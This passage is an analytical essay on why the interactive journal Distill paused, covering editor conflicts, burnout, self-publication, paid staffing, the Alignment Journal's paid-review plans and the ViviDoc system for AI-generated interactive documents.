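| Being a journal | Essential, so academics must see Distill as a primary publication | Gets in the way of Distill's real benefits |

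The 2018 update had already described both the overload and the dual role. Since then, the editors had learned mostly that their remedies hadn't worked.

### Mentorship and the dual role

The editors now thought a journal was a bad way to match mentors with authors. Mentors are most useful when they start early in a project, share the author's interests, and have a manageable number of people to help. Distill's editors had to work with whoever submitted, and their advice often came too late, after the author had settled the article's foundations. Their 2018 rule that authors submit complete articles probably made this worse, because editors first saw most work near the end.

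They also described a new complication. An editor who spent tens of hours improving an article had sometimes contributed as much as an author, and some authors offered the editor co-authorship. This would have been fair, but an editor who accepted could no longer make an independent decision about the article. Even if a colleague made the decision instead, Distill would still have published another article co-written by one of its editors.

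This is a convincing account of why the 2018 reform failed. The editors could either stop mentoring, and lose what they saw as Distill's main function, or continue and keep the dual role. Other journals may not have to face this choice. The conflict arises when the same person helps the author and decides on the paper, and a journal with enough people could divide the two jobs.

### Editor articles

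In 2018 the editors had expected a larger team to reduce conflicts of interest, but when they recruited authors as editors, any later articles by those authors became editor articles too. Critics took such articles as a sign that the journal existed to promote its editors, even when an editor at arm's length had made the decision. This criticism led the editors to hold back several of their own articles that they believed readers would value. They did not say how many, or what the articles were about.

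The editors defended editor articles as one of the good things about Distill, because each took immense effort to try something new in scientific publishing. They suspected that for every critic there were many silent, happy readers, because the journal had a large readership and they received informal praise.

This doesn't answer critics like Anderson, who questioned the journal's independence. A reader can enjoy an article without knowing whether the editors would have accepted it from a stranger. The editors argued more convincingly that if a structure makes useful work look corrupt, the structure may be at fault. If Olah and Carter had published the same articles on their own website, nobody would have expected the decision to be impartial.

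### Why the editors gave up the legitimacy theory

By 2021, the editors had rejected both parts of the theory: that a journal could win credit for unusual work, and that more people would then produce it.

The editors no longer thought that publishing unusual work in a journal like Distill made most institutions take it much more seriously. More liberal institutions would credit a high-quality article wherever it appeared, while more conservative ones would not, even if it appeared in a journal. For journal publication to make much difference, many institutions would have to fall in between, crediting an interactive article only once a journal had accepted it, and the editors evidently thought few did.

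They may have been right, but they cited no hiring or promotion decisions. Few such decisions could have involved Distill articles, because the journal had published few and many of its authors already had jobs in industry. Four years is also a short time to change what universities reward.

Their second reason was that the main bottleneck was the effort an article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills it required. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) similarly points out that individual researchers often lack the time and engineering support for explanations of this kind. The editors had known in 2018 that most researchers lacked the design skills, but their conclusion that providing a venue did little to solve the problem was new in 2021.

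Effort and credit are hard to separate. A hundred hours is a lot to spend on an article that may not count towards a job, but many researchers would spend that long on one that did. If universities had valued a Distill article as highly as a paper at a leading conference, more authors might have learned to design diagrams or found a collaborator who could. By the editors' account, Distill never gained that standing with most institutions, so we can't tell from its history how many people would have written for it if it had.

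### The case for self-publication

The editors concluded that authors should publish most articles themselves, either on one-off websites or on a "Distill Arxiv", a hypothetical site that would host web articles the way arXiv hosts PDFs. Authors could keep using Distill's open-source template, or submit to venues such as VISxAI, a workshop on using visualization to explain AI.

A one-off website also deals with the founders' objection that a blog favours its owner over co-authors, because a site that holds only the article belongs equally to all its authors. The editors cited David Ha, who with various collaborators had used the Distill template to publish articles this way, including one on "world models".

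They also thought self-publication gave people better incentives. In ordinary peer review, authors have the most at stake but little control over the process, while editors and reviewers have less reason to hurry. Authors who ask colleagues for comments can organise the review themselves and have good reason to do it quickly. Their colleagues can concentrate on being helpful because they aren't deciding whether to accept the paper. The editors thought this informal review was often faster and more constructive than formal review.

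The editors agreed that journals can catch errors, filter out weak papers, give junior researchers feedback and make research groups engage with each other's criticism. They doubted that journals did these things well enough to justify the effort. Thousands of papers interest only a few specialists, who are often the people journals ask to review them. The editors would have preferred to concentrate reviewing on controversial and important papers. In their experience with discussion articles, reviewers worked far harder when they thought a paper mattered and expected others to treat their comments as a scientific contribution.

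The editors still expected central, journal-like bodies to play an important role in a few cases. Papers about COVID are probably one, since the editors gave them as an example of research where the public has a compelling interest in avoiding misinformation.

Informal review works best for people who already know the right colleagues. A student at a university with no experts in the field may have nobody to ask, and Distill was a place where a stranger could get detailed help. The editors wanted to free up energy to support junior researchers more effectively, but did not propose a replacement. Olah had himself started by self-publishing, and the editors' new position included no way to persuade the institutions that ignored self-published work.

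### Burnout

Several of Distill's volunteers burned out, which the editors blamed partly on conflicting goals. They wanted to mentor people but had to reject some of them, and they wanted to write beautiful articles while running an independent venue.

The other was unreachable goals. Distill's editors often spent 50 hours or more bringing an early article up to the standard they wanted. They compared this effort to writing a short article of their own. Few people saw this work, and the editors constantly felt they were falling short. They also had trouble deciding how much they owed to the authors who submitted.

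By 2021 the burnout was affecting authors. The editors admitted that their review process, which they had wanted to be fast and hands-on, had become "much slower" and more like a typical journal's. They were no longer sure it was worth authors' time. This is strong evidence that the 2018 reform failed, because the editors had no obvious reason to exaggerate the fault.

The editors also worried that Distill's existence might keep someone else from starting a better version. People discussing the future of machine learning journals kept holding it up as a model, even though its editors had lost faith in it. The editors considered handing it over to new people, but felt protective of what they called its quirkiness and preferred to preserve the journal as it was.

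The editors reasoned that because several volunteers had burned out, the tensions they had described were probably part of the cause. That is plausible, but the volunteers were also all doing demanding unpaid work on top of a regular job, which is a simpler explanation. The hiatus post doesn't show which mattered more. It is a frank account by the people who knew the journal best, but it contains no figures for submissions or review times. The editors had also been struggling with the decision for several years, and tired people may see their difficulties as more inevitable than they are.

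### Would paid staff have saved Distill?

The comments on PabloAMC's Effective Altruism Forum post *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety* (September 2021) turned to why Distill had stopped. One commenter thought Distill's problems were operational and "entirely fixable by money". The commenter saw little sense in a senior editor spending 50 hours on a draft when a journal could hire less senior machine learning practitioners, designers and web engineers to do much of the work.

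Another commenter replied that a journal like Distill would need at least two full-time editors, since the work took rare skill and taste and somebody would have to train and manage the new staff. The commenter thought an editor doing this part-time would soon burn out, because for the first six months or so, managing junior people would be more work than doing the job alone. The commenter later decided this had been too negative and said they would still be excited to see someone fund a new attempt.

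Paid editors could have handled the workload. Someone working 1,800 hours a year could give 22 articles 80 hours each, the editors' upper estimate in 2018. Distill was publishing about six papers a year at the time, so two full-time editors could have provided mentoring for every paper and still had most of their time left for rejected submissions and running the journal. They could also have divided the mentoring and the decisions between them.

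Money would have helped less with the problem of editors publishing in their own journal. Distill could have hired professional editors who never wrote for it, but Olah and Carter would then have had to give up their editorial roles to keep publishing there without suspicion. Money also wouldn't have persuaded a conservative hiring committee to value an interactive article. Lack of staff explains the overload and slow reviews well, and probably much of the burnout, but not why the editors stopped believing in the legitimacy theory.

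It's also unclear whether they could have raised the money. Donors had put $125,000 into the Distill Prize, which shows some willingness to pay for clear explanation, but that amount would not have paid two skilled editors for long. The editors didn't mention trying to raise money for salaries in either post.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is a new journal about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. Its organisers think peer review suffers because journals and conferences give reviewers too little reason to do it well, so they want to pay reviewers to give papers their full attention. The journal may provide some evidence on whether paying reviewers helps.

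Under plans it published in 2026, the Alignment Journal would most likely pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, and the organisers considered an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable. In one sample scheme, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, with double pay for an excellent review and an extra $100 for each week the review is delivered ahead of a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The reviewer could earn another $300 by writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses for potential readers.

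The organisers had already tried a simpler scheme for the proceedings of a 2025 conference, at a cost of about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply to authors. The conference deadline may explain the prompt reports just as well as the payments do, and the organisers had not yet made those payments when they described the trial.

By early September 2026 the Alignment Journal had eight senior editors, two managing editors, a software lead and a head of operations. Donors had funded its first year. It was inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

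In their plans for converting papers into web pages, the organisers wrote that "the Distill post-mortem is well taken" and promised to discuss its lessons in a later post. Their highest priority for the conversion is to avoid wasting authors' time. They do not plan to support interactive content because they think it would take a lot of effort for a modest benefit.

The new journal can therefore test only part of the paid-staff explanation. It should show whether paid reviewers and operations staff can make a small journal fast, especially as the organisers have promised to publish turnaround times, reviewer load and author satisfaction. But it won't help authors with design as Distill did, and the organisers wrote that they were paying reviewers and not editors, who were the overloaded ones at Distill. The journal may also show whether a new venue can win credit for research that machine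 learning conferences undervalue. That is close to Distill's original aim, but the new journal's authors will submit papers in a form that universities already recognise.

### Can AI reduce the effort?

If effort was the main bottleneck, software might help more than a journal could. *ViviDoc* (Tang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites Distill as an example of a site whose articles can take days or weeks to make, and presents a system in which AI agents produce interactive documents. After the user enters a topic, one agent plans the sections and specifies what each interactive diagram should do, a second offers a choice of styles, a third writes the text and code, and a fourth checks the result. The user can edit the plan before the system writes any code, and ask for changes afterwards.

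The researchers took 101 topics from existing interactive documents, some of them on Distill, and compared ViviDoc with three other AI agent systems. Twelve people then rated documents on nine of the topics without knowing which system had made them. ViviDoc, running without human help, averaged 4.43 out of 5 for content richness and 4.33 for interaction design. The best of the other systems scored 2.79 and 3.55. In a separate study, 12 people made two documents each and rated their satisfaction with the results at 4.58 out of 5.

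These are good results for a system that needs only a topic, and newer models would probably do better. But Tang and colleagues did not compare its documents with the human-made ones its topics came from, so we don't know how close it comes to Distill's standard. They also did not measure how many hours it saved an author. The raters judged richness and design, not accuracy, and the fourth agent mainly checks that the document is complete and its code is valid.

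ViviDoc most obviously reduces the web development work, which is only part of producing an article. For the article on value learning, Greydanus's work other than web development included re-reading a textbook, watching a course of lectures and spending a lot of time at a whiteboard. ViviDoc's topics came from documents whose authors had already worked out how to explain them.
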